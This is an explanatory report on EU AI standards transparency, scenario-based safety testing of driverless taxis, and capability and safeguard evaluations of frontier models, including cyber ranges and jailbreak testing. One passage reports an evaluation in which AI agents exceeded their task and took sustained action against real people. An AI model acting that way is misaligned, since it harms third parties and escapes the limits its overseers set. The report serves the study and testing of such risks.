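This is a good argument against banning conflicts of interest but a weak one against disclosing them, because a rule that experts must state their employer and clients would exclude nobody. Disclosure would also help the Commission check the reports that its standardisation request requires from CEN and CENELEC every six months on how they have ensured appropriate representation. The Commission can hardly check those reports if it does not know whom the experts represent.

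In her April letter, Anjinho thanked the Commission for clarifying its role, but she was not satisfied on transparency and asked for a meeting before 16 June. She wanted to know whether the Commission had legal instruments to require more openness from the standards bodies, and how it would handle future requests for documents.

### The case for confidentiality and industry expertise

Industry experts know how AI systems fail and what a test costs to run. A committee without them might require logs that no system can produce, or an accuracy test that works only in a laboratory. A rule that no provider could follow would not protect the public. Companies are also the main users of the standards, and the Commission considers it reasonable for them to have a central role in the drafting.

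Confidentiality has advantages. An engineer may be more willing to admit a flaw in her company's test method if a competitor cannot publish the remark. Delegates can back down from a position more easily in private. Confidentiality can also protect copyrighted material that experts contribute from their employers. Drafts can change so much that an early version would mislead anyone who used it to prepare for the final standard.

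National standards bodies sell standards, and a free late draft could compete with the finished product. A CEN and CENELEC survey of their members found that half, 22 organisations, get more than 40% of their revenue from one business model. Some of these rely on public funding, but for those that rely on sales, free access threatens the income that pays for the work.

CEN and CENELEC also say they have told the public more about the AI standards than they usually do. Besides the public enquiry, JTC 21 has its own website and a LinkedIn group, and the inclusiveness newsletter had about 500 subscribers by early 2026. The European Commission says people who want to see the minutes can register with their national body and ask to take part.

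That route is only partly open. A member of a non-profit organisation told Corporate Europe Observatory that it took nine months just to get access to documents. The European Commission's *NSBs peer-review (including SMEs and civil society inclusiveness)* (2024) found that eight of the 14 member states that answered a survey had no contact person to help small firms, societal groups or academics take part in national standards work. Under CEN-CENELEC's rules, working documents should not leave the bodies that cooperate in the work, so participants cannot freely share what they read.

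The code of conduct forbids participants from revealing each other's identity or affiliation when they use information that is not in the official minutes, unless they have prior consent. Corporate Europe Observatory quotes the ban without these limits, which appear in the full sentence that the European Commission gave the Ombudsman. The rule protects people from having their remarks quoted against them. CEN and CENELEC can still ask experts to agree to a public list of names.

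The arguments for confidentiality therefore justify withholding things such as who said what in a meeting and perhaps the early drafts. They are much weaker as reasons to withhold the names of participants' employers and clients, because a list of those would not reveal a draft or reduce sales of the finished standard. The French, British and Dutch bodies have published enough about the membership of their AI committees for outsiders to count the companies on them, so data protection law does not seem to make disclosure impossible.

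### The outcome of November 2026

The European Ombudsman closed case 1974/2025/MIK without finding maladministration. In the summary of her decision, she accepts that the Commission has taken concrete steps to hold the standards bodies accountable and notes that it is working to involve more of civil society in the process.

She was more critical of the secrecy. She encouraged the Commission to use the means it has to get the standards bodies to be more open, and suggested several ways to do so. Her office announced the result on 27 November in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (European Ombudsman, 2026).

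Corporate Europe Observatory won some support for its demands but no right to the documents. The Ombudsman cannot compel the Commission to follow her suggestions, and the Commission has limited power over the internal rules of private organisations. The Commission could still require CEN and CENELEC to publish the experts' affiliations as part of its next request for AI standards. They could refuse the request, but they would then give up the chance to write standards with legal effect.

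Legislators could go further and make disclosure a legal duty. The Commission has proposed a new regulation on European standardisation to replace Regulation 1025/2012, as Adach (2026) reported in *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012* for OpenForum Europe, a think tank that promotes open technology. A disclosure rule in the new regulation would cover every harmonised standard, not only those for AI, and would apply whether or not the Commission asked for disclosure.

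## Designing test scenarios for systems with a defined task

A provider can plan tests for a CV-sorting tool or a driverless taxi in some detail because it knows what the system is for and where people will use it. Article 9 of the AI Act relies on this knowledge when it requires a provider to test a high-risk system before putting it on the market. The provider must use "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit the system's intended purpose, according to the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). A probabilistic threshold is a limit on how often the system may fail. Article 9 sets no such limit and describes no tests, and the European standards on accuracy and robustness are still drafts, so for now the provider has to set the limits and design the tests itself.

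Carmakers and their regulators have the most experience designing test scenarios of this kind. The table shows the usual steps for a hypothetical driverless taxi, with the closest provision of the AI Act.

| Step | Example | AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| State the intended use and operating conditions | Carry passengers on the freeways of one region, day and night, but not in snow | Article 3(12) |
| List the hazards | Another car cuts in; road works close a lane | Article 9(2) |
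| Describe situations, including foreseeable misuse | A passenger opens a door while the taxi is moving | Article 9(2) |
| Vary the details | Speed, distance, light, road surface | Article 9(6), consistent performance |
| Fix the pass criterion | No collision if the other car leaves a stated gap | Article 9(8) |
| Run the tests | Simulation, test track, public road | Article 9(6) to (8) |
| Estimate the remaining risk | Expected crashes per million miles, by severity | Article 9(5) |

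Article 9 does not cover cars. They belong to a group of products in Annex I for which EU vehicle law sets the tests, and the Commission must take the AI Act's requirements into account when it writes new vehicle rules. The method is the same, though, and the vehicle rules contain the kind of figures that the AI standards still lack.

### Operating conditions and hazards

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets out the EU's rules for approving driverless vehicles. The manufacturer must define an "operational design domain", the conditions in which the vehicle is designed to drive, such as region, road type, weather and time of day. The vehicle must detect when it is about to leave these conditions and bring itself to a safe stop.

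The AI Act's counterpart is the intended purpose, which includes the uses described in the provider's advertising as well as in its instructions. A company that promotes a system for winter use cannot justify leaving snow out of its tests by omitting it from the manual.

Tests can be stricter when a system operates under narrow conditions. In March 2026 the European Commission added detailed scenarios for automated valet parking, in which a car parks itself at no more than 30 km/h. The car must avoid every collision with anything that crosses its path or cuts in ahead of it, whereas faster vehicles are excused if another car cuts in too suddenly. In one test in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026), the tester places an object in the car's path at up to eight kinds of location, including behind a curve and at both ends of a ramp. The car must stop, then continue once the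 tester removes the object.

The test object represents the smallest vulnerable road user that the system can detect, and the manufacturer specifies its size. A manufacturer with poor sensors could therefore pass by choosing a large object. The approval authority can prevent this by requiring an object the size of a small child, because it sets the pass criteria and may add tests.

Engineers list hazards using experts' knowledge and records of accidents and ordinary traffic. *Formalizing scenarios for safety testing* (Hungar, 2018) sets out a chart with a row for each hazard, such as an obstruction, a car cutting in or a car leaving its lane. The engineer rates how often the hazard arises, how critical it is and how severe the harm could be, then adds up the rows to get the overall risk. The Commission's rules also require scenarios in which part of the vehicle fails, because a car that handles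 a sudden obstacle well may not do so with a broken sensor.

### From a sentence to a test

The German research project PEGASUS developed much of the current method between January 2016 and June 2019. It was meant to produce generally accepted criteria, tools and scenarios for approving highly automated vehicles. The economics ministry funded it, and Audi and Opel were among the participants, according to *PEGASUS*, a page by the German Aerospace Center (DLR).

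Menzel, Bagschik and Maurer (2018), in *Scenarios for Development, Test and Validation of Automated Vehicles*, describe the three levels of detail associated with the project. Experts need sentences they can discuss, while a simulator needs exact numbers. A functional scenario is a description in words. A logical scenario replaces the words with ranges of values, and a concrete scenario picks one value from each range. For a car that cuts in ahead of a taxi, the levels might look like this:

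| Level | Example |
|---|---|
| Functional | On a motorway, a slower car cuts in ahead of the taxi |
| Logical | Taxi at 60 to 120 km/h; other car 10 to 60 km/h slower; gap of 3 to 80 metres |
| Concrete | Taxi at 100 km/h; other car at 60 km/h; gap of 20 metres |

Testers can run only the concrete scenario. To turn it into a test case, they add the expected behaviour and the acceptable variation. The logical scenario can also include probabilities (for instance, that small gaps are rarer than large ones) and conditions that rule out impossible combinations.

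Six details with ten possible values each give a million concrete scenarios for this one sentence. Engineers reduce the number by testing one example from each group of similar cases, concentrating on values at the edges of the ranges, and choosing combinations systematically. Menzel and colleagues point out that these techniques produce test cases but do not establish how many are enough.

ISO 34502, an international standard published in 2022, applies scenario-based testing to automated driving on motorways and similar roads. It groups critical scenarios by whether the difficulty comes from what the car perceives, what other traffic does, or how the car responds to its controls. The grouping helps engineers notice omissions. For example, a team that has tested a hundred ways another vehicle can cut in may find it has no scenario in which low sun blinds a camera or a gust pushes the car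 sideways.

### A pass criterion fixed in advance

For cut-ins, the European Commission sets a threshold based on the time to collision, which is the gap divided by the difference in speed. The car must avoid a collision if this time is longer than

v / (2β) + ρ + τ / 2,

where v is the difference in speed, β is the car's maximum braking, ρ is the 0.1 seconds it needs to start braking, and τ is the time it takes to reach full braking. The first term covers the braking itself and the other two cover the delay. For a vehicle with seated and belted passengers, β is 6 metres per second squared and τ is 0.3 seconds. If passengers are standing or unbelted, β is only 2.4, because hard braking would throw them over, and τ is 0.12 seconds.

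| Difference in speed | Threshold, belted passengers | Threshold, standing or unbelted passengers |
|---|---|---|
| 20 km/h | 0.71 s (4 m) | 1.32 s (7 m) |
| 40 km/h | 1.18 s (13 m) | 2.47 s (27 m) |
| 60 km/h | 1.64 s (27 m) | 3.63 s (61 m) |

In the concrete scenario above, the difference in speed is 40 km/h and the gap is 20 metres, so the time to collision is 1.8 seconds. A taxi with belted passengers must avoid the crash. With a gap of 10 metres, the time would be 0.9 seconds, and a collision would not in itself count as a failure. The duty to avoid a crash applies only if the other vehicle was visible for at least 0.72 seconds before it cut in.

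The formula is exact, but it depends on a judgement about what to expect of the car. Many cars can brake harder than 6 metres per second squared on a dry road, but the criterion has to hold in all weather, which may explain the lower figure. Because the number is in the rules, a manufacturer cannot change it after seeing the results. The approval authority also chooses which combinations of speed, distance and other details to test, so the manufacturer cannot prepare for just a few known cases.

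A car could pass every cut-in test and still be dangerous overall. The Commission therefore suggests a second kind of criterion, one death per ten million hours of operation (10⁻⁷ per hour). It based the figure on accident data for buses, coaches, trucks and cars. The figure is indicative, and a manufacturer may use another measure if it can show that the risk is no higher than that of comparable transport with human drivers.

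### The UN rules of 2026

In June 2026 the UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving. CTV News reported that it held two votes on identical requirements. Countries in a 1958 agreement will accept one another's approvals under the new rules. The United States, Canada and China voted under a separate 1998 agreement, which does not provide for mutual acceptance. The secretary of the UN working party expected the rules to enter into force in January 2027, although UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) said this would take roughly one month.

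The system must drive at least as well as a competent human. Manufacturers must have an audited safety management system and show, through simulation, track tests and road trials, that the vehicle poses no unreasonable risk. They must also record safety data and keep monitoring the vehicles in use.

Japan's representative, who co-chaired the drafting group, explained that the rules rely more on safety management, monitoring and the "safety case", according to GlobalAutoRegs, a database of vehicle regulations. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It can cover situations that have no standard test. But the manufacturer decides which argument to make, and an assessor has to judge whether it is convincing, which is harder than measuring whether a car stopped in time.

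### Simulation, track and road

| Method | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Runs huge numbers of variations, including crashes, without danger | The model may misrepresent sensors, road surfaces or people |
| Test track | Uses the real car in conditions that testers can repeat | Each run takes time, and the surroundings are simpler than real traffic |
| Public road | Includes situations nobody thought to list | Dangerous situations are rare and testers cannot repeat them exactly |

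Simulation, track tests and road tests work best together. Engineers can simulate thousands of cut-ins, in which another vehicle moves into the car's lane, to find the gap at which crashes begin, then repeat the cases near that limit on a track. Suppose the simulated car stops two metres short of the other vehicle and the real one stops half a metre short. Both pass, but the simulation overestimates the remaining distance by a metre and a half, so some cases that narrowly pass in simulation would be collisions in reality. Road tests then help to find situations missing from the simulation and track tests.

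Under the EU rules, a manufacturer must compare its simulations with physical tests and cannot obtain approval from simulation alone. The approval authority must carry out or witness a minimum set of track and road tests. A June 2026 proposal for the UN rules would require manufacturers to document the purpose and limits of each set of simulation tools, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026).

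### How many clean trials are enough

A system that never fails in testing may still fail in use, because the test may have been too short. Suppose the system has the same probability *p* of failing in every trial, and the trials are independent. The probability of *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If this is below 5%, a clean result would be surprising, and engineers can reject that value of *p* with 95% confidence. The highest value they cannot reject satisfies

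(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *n* = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*).

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and for small *p* the natural logarithm of 1 − *p* is about −*p*, so the upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/*n*. To show that a system fails less than once in 1,000 trials, a provider needs 2,995 trials without a failure. If the system fails once, the provider needs roughly 4,740 trials in all.

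A provider can misuse the calculation by repeating the whole test until it gets a clean run. A system that fails once in 1,000 trials has a 5% chance of passing the first time but a 23% chance of passing at least once in five attempts. An assessor therefore needs to see the failed attempts too. The trials should also be independent, because 2,995 nearly identical cut-ins provide much less evidence than 2,995 different ones.

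Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, applied the same reasoning to cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show that it was at least as safe, a driverless fleet would have to cover 275 million miles (3 divided by that rate) without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take twelve and a half years to cover that distance.

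Measuring the death rate takes even longer than setting an upper bound. To estimate it to within 20%, a company would need to observe about 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles of driving at the human death rate. A road trial also could not realistically demonstrate the Commission's figure of one death in ten million hours, because a manufacturer would need 30 million hours without a death, or 1.5 billion kilometres at an average of 50 km/h.

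These distances are the main reason for scenario-based testing. In ordinary driving, a car may go a long way between dangerous cut-ins, while testers can stage dozens in a day. But scenario tests alone do not show how often such situations occur on the road.

### What Waymo's data can show

Some of what was impractical to measure in 2016 can now be measured. In September 2026, Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Alphabet, published data on 271 million driverless miles, almost exactly the distance Kalra and Paddock had calculated. Its cars were in 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have been over the same distance, a reduction of 82%, according to Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026). The two figures imply about 185 injury crashes, compared with about 1,025 for human drivers, a difference that is very unlikely to be due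 to chance.

Deaths are still too rare for a precise comparison. At the rate Kalra and Paddock used, human drivers would have had only about three deaths over 271 million miles, so one or two more or fewer would greatly change the result.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by US insurers, also found a large advantage for Waymo. Its study covered roughly 50 million miles and counted 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, which makes Waymo's rate 68% lower, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). The IIHS result matters because Waymo produced the 82% figure itself and chose the human benchmark.

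The comparison depends on that benchmark. Human drivers do not report every minor crash, and they drive in places and weather that Waymo avoids. Hughes (2026) observes in *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers* that crash data for driverless cars is much harder to sort through than data for human drivers. These problems could change the size of the advantage, but only a very large flaw in the benchmark could remove it.

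Both studies report averages over the roads and software versions Waymo used at the time, so they are good evidence about the service as a whole but weaker evidence about a new software version, a new city or an unusual kind of road. Results also vary among existing cities. Carscoops' *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (2026) describes Austin as an exception to the IIHS average.

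### Weighting the results

A test set usually contains a much larger share of difficult situations than ordinary use does, so the share of tests a system fails is not its failure rate in ordinary use. Suppose a driverless taxi meets three types of situation, any breach of a pass criterion counts as a failure, and most breaches are as minor as braking too hard.

| Situation | Share of use | Failure rate | Failures per 100,000 situations |
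|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary traffic | 95% | 0.1% | 95 |
| Heavy rain | 4.9% | 1% | 49 |
| Lane closures | 0.1% | 20% | 20 |
| All | 100% | 0.164% | 164 |

To get the failure rate in use, the provider multiplies each of the three failure rates by the matching share of use and adds the results, which gives 0.164%. A plain average of the three rates is 7%, more than forty times as high.

The weighted figure is the right one for estimating how many failures passengers will experience, but its accuracy depends on the shares of use behind it. If a summer of road works raised lane closures from 0.1% to 1% of situations, and the share of ordinary traffic fell to match, the failure rate would more than double to 0.34% without any change in the taxi.

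The 7% is not an estimate of risk on the road, and it depends on how the engineers divide up the situations. If they split ordinary traffic into ten types with the same failure rate, the average drops to 1.8%. But as long as the list stays the same, the unweighted average can help them compare two versions of the software, because it clearly shows progress on rare situations.

For road workers at lane closures, the 20% failure rate there matters more than either average. Only 20 of the 164 failures happen at closures, so a company that looked only at the total would work on ordinary traffic first. That would be the wrong order if a failure at a closure can kill someone and most other failures cause only minor harm, such as a spilled drink. This is why Article 9 requires the provider to judge the risk of each hazard as well as the total.

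Random sampling would probably not reveal the problem. A sample of 3,000 situations from ordinary use would include about three lane closures, and the taxi would get through all three about half the time. Fifty staged closures would produce about ten failures.

### The closed lanes of California

On 5 November 2026, three Waymo cars drove into an active construction closure on U.S. Route 101 near Burlingame, California. The next day, another tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic in San Francisco. The California Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from all the state's freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard", according to the Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). Waymo said the construction zone incidents involved no injuries or collisions, and paused its freeway service in other states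 as well.

Waymo and the regulator could both be right about safety. Nobody was hurt in these incidents, so they wouldn't count as injury crashes, and Waymo's 82% figure could still hold. The regulator was concerned that the cars kept making the same mistake in one type of situation, near people working on foot.

Road works are an obvious hazard, so the case is a poor example of a situation that the testers failed to list. The EU's rules do not apply in California, but they include tests with cones, temporary signs and access restrictions, and with officers who order the car to stop. Waymo also knew about the problem. Its cars had entered construction zones on 18 May, and the November incidents came after restrictions and corrective measures, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026).

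So the gap is more likely to be in the concrete scenarios. "The taxi meets a closed lane" is one functional scenario, but the cones may be far apart or knocked over, a truck may hide the sign, or the crew may still be setting up the closure. A repair that works for the closures recorded in May could fail on one with a different layout. The department's statement does not give the technical cause.

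The ban lasts until Waymo shows that its corrections are effective. Waymo could do this by setting aside a varied set of closures that its engineers never use while fixing the software, and running them only at the end. To show a failure rate below 1 in 1,000 closures, it would need 2,995 runs without a failure. Waymo could realistically get that many different closures only in simulation, and would have to check on a track that the simulated cones and workers are realistic enough for the car's sensors.

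Every list of situations leaves some out. Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed a way to roughly estimate the probability that the next situation will be of a new type. It divides the number of types seen exactly once by the number of situations observed. If a company has logged 10,000 unusual situations and 12 types appear only once, the next unusual situation has about a 0.12% chance of being a new type. The estimate depends on how finely the company sorts situations into types, but if it does not fall as the log grows, the list is still far from complete.

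The usual protection in unfamiliar situations is the safe stop that the EU rules require at the edge of the operating conditions. It works only if the car detects that something is wrong. If the software mistakes a closed lane for an open one, nothing triggers the stop. Manufacturers therefore also need to monitor cars in use and turn each new kind of incident into a set of related test scenarios.

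### Testing on real people under Article 60

A CV-sorting tool has the same need for realistic tests, because a laboratory cannot reproduce how a busy recruiter will react to the tool's advice. The AI Act generally exempts testing before a system goes on the market, but Osborne Clarke's text shows that the exemption does not cover tests in real-world conditions. For these, Article 60 sets safeguards that apply to the sensitive uses in Annex III, among others:

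- **Approval:** the provider submits a plan covering the test's aims, methods, place, participants and duration to the national market surveillance authority. If the authority does not answer within 30 days, this counts as approval unless national law rules that out.
- **Registration:** the provider enters the test in an EU database.
- **Time limit:** the test may last six months, and the provider can extend it by another six if it notifies the authority and explains why.
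- **Consent:** participants must give informed consent and can withdraw at any time without giving a reason. There is a narrow exception for law enforcement.
- **Oversight:** qualified people supervise the test, and vulnerable participants receive suitable protection.
- **Reversibility:** people must be able to reverse or disregard the system's output.
- **Incidents:** the provider reports serious incidents and suspends the test if it cannot immediately reduce the danger.

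It is easier to guarantee that a hiring tool's decisions can be reversed than a car's, because a recruiter can read the rejected CVs before anyone receives a letter, while a collision cannot be undone. In 2026, legislators added a separate provision, Article 60a, to cover AI in road vehicles.

The safeguards also affect the results. Applicants who fear a machine will treat them unfairly may be the least willing to take part, so the tool could look fairer among volunteers than it would among all applicants. Recruiters who know they are in a test may check the tool's advice more carefully than they would a year later. The provider can partly correct for who volunteers by comparing the volunteers with the other applicants and reporting how many people refused.

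Small groups are also hard to test. If 5,000 applicants take part and 2% have a particular disability, the test includes 100 people with that disability. Even if the tool makes no mistakes with them, the upper bound on its error rate for the group is still about 3%. A provider that set a threshold of 1 in 1,000 would need about 3,000 such applicants, and would have to make up the difference with constructed or historical CVs.

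## Designing tests for general-purpose models

Unlike a CV-sorting tool, a large language model has no single purpose. The same model may draft a wedding speech and look for security holes in a company's software. Its developer cannot list its operating conditions or estimate what share of its use falls into each type of situation, and so cannot calculate a weighted failure rate like the driverless taxi's. Some users also deliberately look for harmful uses, whereas few drivers try to make a taxi crash.

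Evaluators usually choose a harm first and then design a test for it. This makes the job manageable, but the tests cover only the harms that someone has thought of.

### From a harm to a decision

For a cyberattack on a company, the steps might look like this:

| Step | Example |
|---|---|
| Name the harm | Criminals with little expertise break into a well-defended company |
| Describe the path | Get into one machine, gain wider access, move through the network, reach the target |
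| Choose a warning sign | A model completes the whole path without human help |
| Build tasks | A simulated network with realistic defences |
| Bring out the model's full ability | Safeguards off, suitable tools, plenty of time |
| Set a threshold | Success against hardened targets, given only a general goal |
| Decide what follows | Stronger safeguards before release, or no release |

Evaluators cannot test the harm itself, so the value of a test depends heavily on how well they describe the steps that lead to it. A capability is a useful warning sign if attackers need it to succeed and don't yet have it. If a model only speeds up a step that attackers already find easy, a high score indicates little added danger.

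Tests of single steps need few resources and show where a model gets stuck, but they can be poor predictors of whether it will complete a whole task. A model that completes each of ten steps 90% of the time, independently, completes all ten only 35% of the time. If it can notice a failed step and try again, it will do much better. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an outside evaluation of an OpenAI model, therefore included tests of both single tasks and complete attacks. GPT-6 Astra solved 20 of 22 single tasks at least once. On complete attacks, which also require a model to plan and recover from mistakes, its average success rate was 59%, up from 27% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

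Elicitation is the work of bringing out a model's full ability. A vague instruction, a missing tool or a short time limit can make a dangerous model look harmless. To prevent this, evaluators may improve the instructions, add tools, allow more computing time or give the model extra training. They may also switch off its safeguards, because an attacker might find a way around them or steal the model.

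### The Zero Energy test

The UK government's AI Security Institute published a test of this kind in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* on 1 December 2026. Zero Energy is a cyber range, a simulated computer network for practising attacks. It has stronger defences than an earlier range, The Last Ones, which imitated a small, weakly defended company and contained a deliberate way in. Zero Energy's designers left no such route.

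The institute spent five months designing, building and securing the range. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the security firm SpecterOps helped build it and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. Two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, solved the range the first time the institute tested them.

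| Model | Runs solved | Median successful run |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | All 11 completed runs | 42.6 hours, $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | All 12 runs | 15.4 hours, $168 |

The models also formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which the institute had not seen in its ranges before.

By the rule for clean trials, twelve successes in twelve runs still allow a true failure rate of up to about 22%. That matters little here, because an attacker who succeeds 78% of the time is already dangerous, though the same failure rate would be unacceptable in a car's brakes. The word "completed" matters more, because it means the count may exclude unfinished runs. Excluding a run is fair if the equipment broke down, but it would hide a failure if the model ran out of time.

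Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) describes two weaknesses in the test. No security team was watching the network, so the models did not need to avoid detection. A setup error also gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. These weaknesses make the result weaker evidence of how the models would perform against a real company, whose staff might notice an intruder within fifteen hours.

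The institute deliberately tested the models without safeguards because it wanted to know what they could do, rather than what OpenAI would let the public do with them. The result therefore doesn't show whether a customer could use the public version to break into a company.

### What crossing a threshold triggers

OpenAI sets its thresholds in its Preparedness Framework, the company's own rules for managing severe risks. According to OpenAI, a model can reach the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity in either of two ways:

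- It finds and exploits previously unknown flaws of every severity level in many well-defended, real-world critical systems, without human help.
- It devises and carries out a new kind of attack on hardened targets, given only a high-level goal.

Zero Energy is good evidence of a model's ability to attack a hardened target, though the target was one simulated network. It is weaker evidence of the ability to find unknown flaws in many real systems. Irregular's FrontierCyber tests measure that ability more directly because they use real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra solved 63% of the challenges labelled easy, 30% of the medium ones, 39% of the hard ones and none of the "elite" ones. The definition does not give a number for "many", so someone still has to decide whether these results amount to many systems.

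OpenAI first wrote that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, and later that it believed the model had reached that level. The AI Security Institute's results support the Critical rating for both new models. Under OpenAI's rules, a model at this level "requires stronger safeguards during development and before release", as quoted by OODA Loop.

OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra even though the model had reached the threshold. A developer may release a model that crosses a capability threshold if its safeguards are good enough, whereas a toy that fails the small parts test cannot be sold as it is. Once a model can carry out a serious attack, the case for releasing it depends mainly on tests of its safeguards.

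### Capability, behaviour, safeguards and people

Evaluators use four main kinds of test, and a good result in one cannot replace the others.

| Kind of test | What it measures | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Capability test | What a model can do | Poor elicitation makes the model look weak |
| Behaviour test | What a model tends to do when it has a choice | Good behaviour may not carry over to other situations |
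| Safeguard test | Whether refusals, filters and monitoring stop misuse | Real attackers may be more inventive than the testers |
| Study of people using the model | How much more people achieve with its help | Participants may be too few, or unlike real attackers |

In August 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute reported an incident that illustrates the difference between capability and behaviour. It had given AI agents internet access during a cyber evaluation to mirror the tools of a real attacker. In a small number of runs, the agents went beyond their task and took sustained action against real people (*Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, 2026). The evaluation was meant to measure how well the agents could hack, but it also showed that they did not always stay within their instructions.

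In a safeguard test, evaluators turn the protections back on and try to defeat them. Many use jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get a model to do something it should refuse. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests on the company's own cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. According to its safety overview, OpenAI also repeats jailbreaks that worked in earlier rounds. This catches old weaknesses that return, but evaluators need new rounds of attacks to find new ones.

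Studies of people, often called human uplift studies, come closest to measuring the harm itself. Evaluators might ask two groups of novices to carry out a harmless laboratory task that resembles a step towards a biological weapon, and give only one group the model. If 30 of 100 people succeed with the model and 20 of 100 without it, the difference is 10 percentage points, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about −2 to 22, so the study could not establish whether the model helped. Reporting the result as "no uplift" would also be wrong, because the data are compatible with a doubling of the success rate. Such studies are also slow, and a new model may appear before the evaluators have analysed the results for the old one.

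### What the Code of Practice requires

The EU's main guidance on these tests is the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which developers can choose to sign. Experts including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio led the drafting of its Safety and Security chapter, which applies only to models with "systemic risk", the AI Act's term for large-scale risks from the most capable models.

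Signatories must always consider four risks:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents
- loss of human control over a model
- large-scale cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers

They must also look for others. For each risk they develop scenarios, test the model, estimate the probability and severity of harm, and decide whether the risk is acceptable. The full text on artificialintelligenceact.eu contains these commitments on evaluation:

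- Use methods that suit the model and the risk, and include open-ended testing to look for unexpected behaviour.
- Make sure that results are accurate within the test, that they are a reasonable guide to behaviour outside it, and that others can reproduce them.
- Match the elicitation skills of the attackers in the scenario, and the tools that ordinary users of the model are likely to have.
- Test safeguards under attack, in as much depth as the decision depends on them.
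- Give qualified evaluators enough access, computing power and time. For most risks and methods, 20 business days is appropriate.

Signatories must also generally bring in independent external evaluators. They commit to running lighter tests, such as automated ones, at chosen points during development and after release. A developer could run one each time it has used a certain amount of additional computing power, so that it can find dangerous capabilities before the model is finished.

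Developers decide how much risk is acceptable by defining tiers of risk, based mainly on capabilities. The tiers must be measurable, and the model must be below at least one of them, so a developer whose model reaches the top tier has to define a higher one. Developers must also add a safety margin for uncertainty, including the possibility that their tests underestimated the model. If the risk is too high, they must restrict or withhold the model, add safeguards and assess it again.

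The Code is more demanding than the planned standards for high-risk systems in how it defines the "state of the art", which both call for. The Commission's standards request defines it as accepted good practice, while the Code defines it as "the forefront of relevant research, governance, and technology". Under the Code, a developer therefore cannot defend an outdated evaluation by pointing out that its competitors use it too.

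But the developer still sets the tiers and the margin, and its choice of scenario determines how hard it must test. For protecting models against theft, the Code specifies one type of attacker, equivalent to ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million. It sets no such minimum for elicitation, so a developer whose scenario involves a lone amateur can test less thoroughly than one whose scenario involves a well-funded gang.

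Testing methods can at least be compared across companies. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compared those of eight developers with the Code's commitment on elicitation. These methods included flexible limits on the amount of text a model can process in cyber tests, and scores based on five tries in weapons-related tests.

### Why there are no harmonised standards for these models yet

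A developer that follows the Code gets less legal protection than one that follows a cited harmonised standard. Following the Code does not conclusively prove compliance with the AI Act, and the European Commission notes that only harmonised standards give a presumption of conformity. This difference has mattered more since 2 August 2026, when the Commission's enforcement powers over these models took effect. They include the powers to request information, access models and recall them, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

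Under ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 40 AI Act Harmonised standards and standardisation deliverables*, a cited standard can give general-purpose models a presumption of conformity, as it can for high-risk systems. But the ten subjects in the Commission's current request for standards all concern high-risk systems. The Commission has delayed work on standards for general-purpose models because it wants to test the Code first, according to MLex's *EU’s wait-and-see approach leaves standards for AI models up in the air*. In the meantime, the Code's recitals suggest that signatories may be able to rely on international standards that cover the same subjects.

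A good reason to wait is that a standard prescribing particular tasks would probably be obsolete before anyone could cite it. EN 18286 took nearly three and a half years from request to legal effect, while Zero Energy took five months to build and the first models to solve it did so at once. But as long as each developer chooses its own tiers and scoring rules, regulators will struggle to compare companies' claims.

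CEN and CENELEC could start by standardizing how developers report test results, because reporting changes more slowly than the tests. A standard could require developers to disclose the number of runs, the reasons for excluding any, the tools and computing time available to the model, and the rule for turning individual attempts into a score.

### How the scoring rule changes the verdict

Suppose a model has a probability *p* of success on each try and the tries are independent. Over *k* tries, it succeeds at least once with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ and every time with probability *p*ᵏ. Evaluators often write the "at least once" score as pass@*k* and the "every time" score as pass^*k*. For a model that succeeds on 90% of its tries, the results for five tries are far apart:

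| Scoring rule | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| One try | 0.9 | 90% |
| At least once in five tries | 1 − 0.1⁵ | 99.999% |
| Every time in five tries | 0.9⁵ | 59% |

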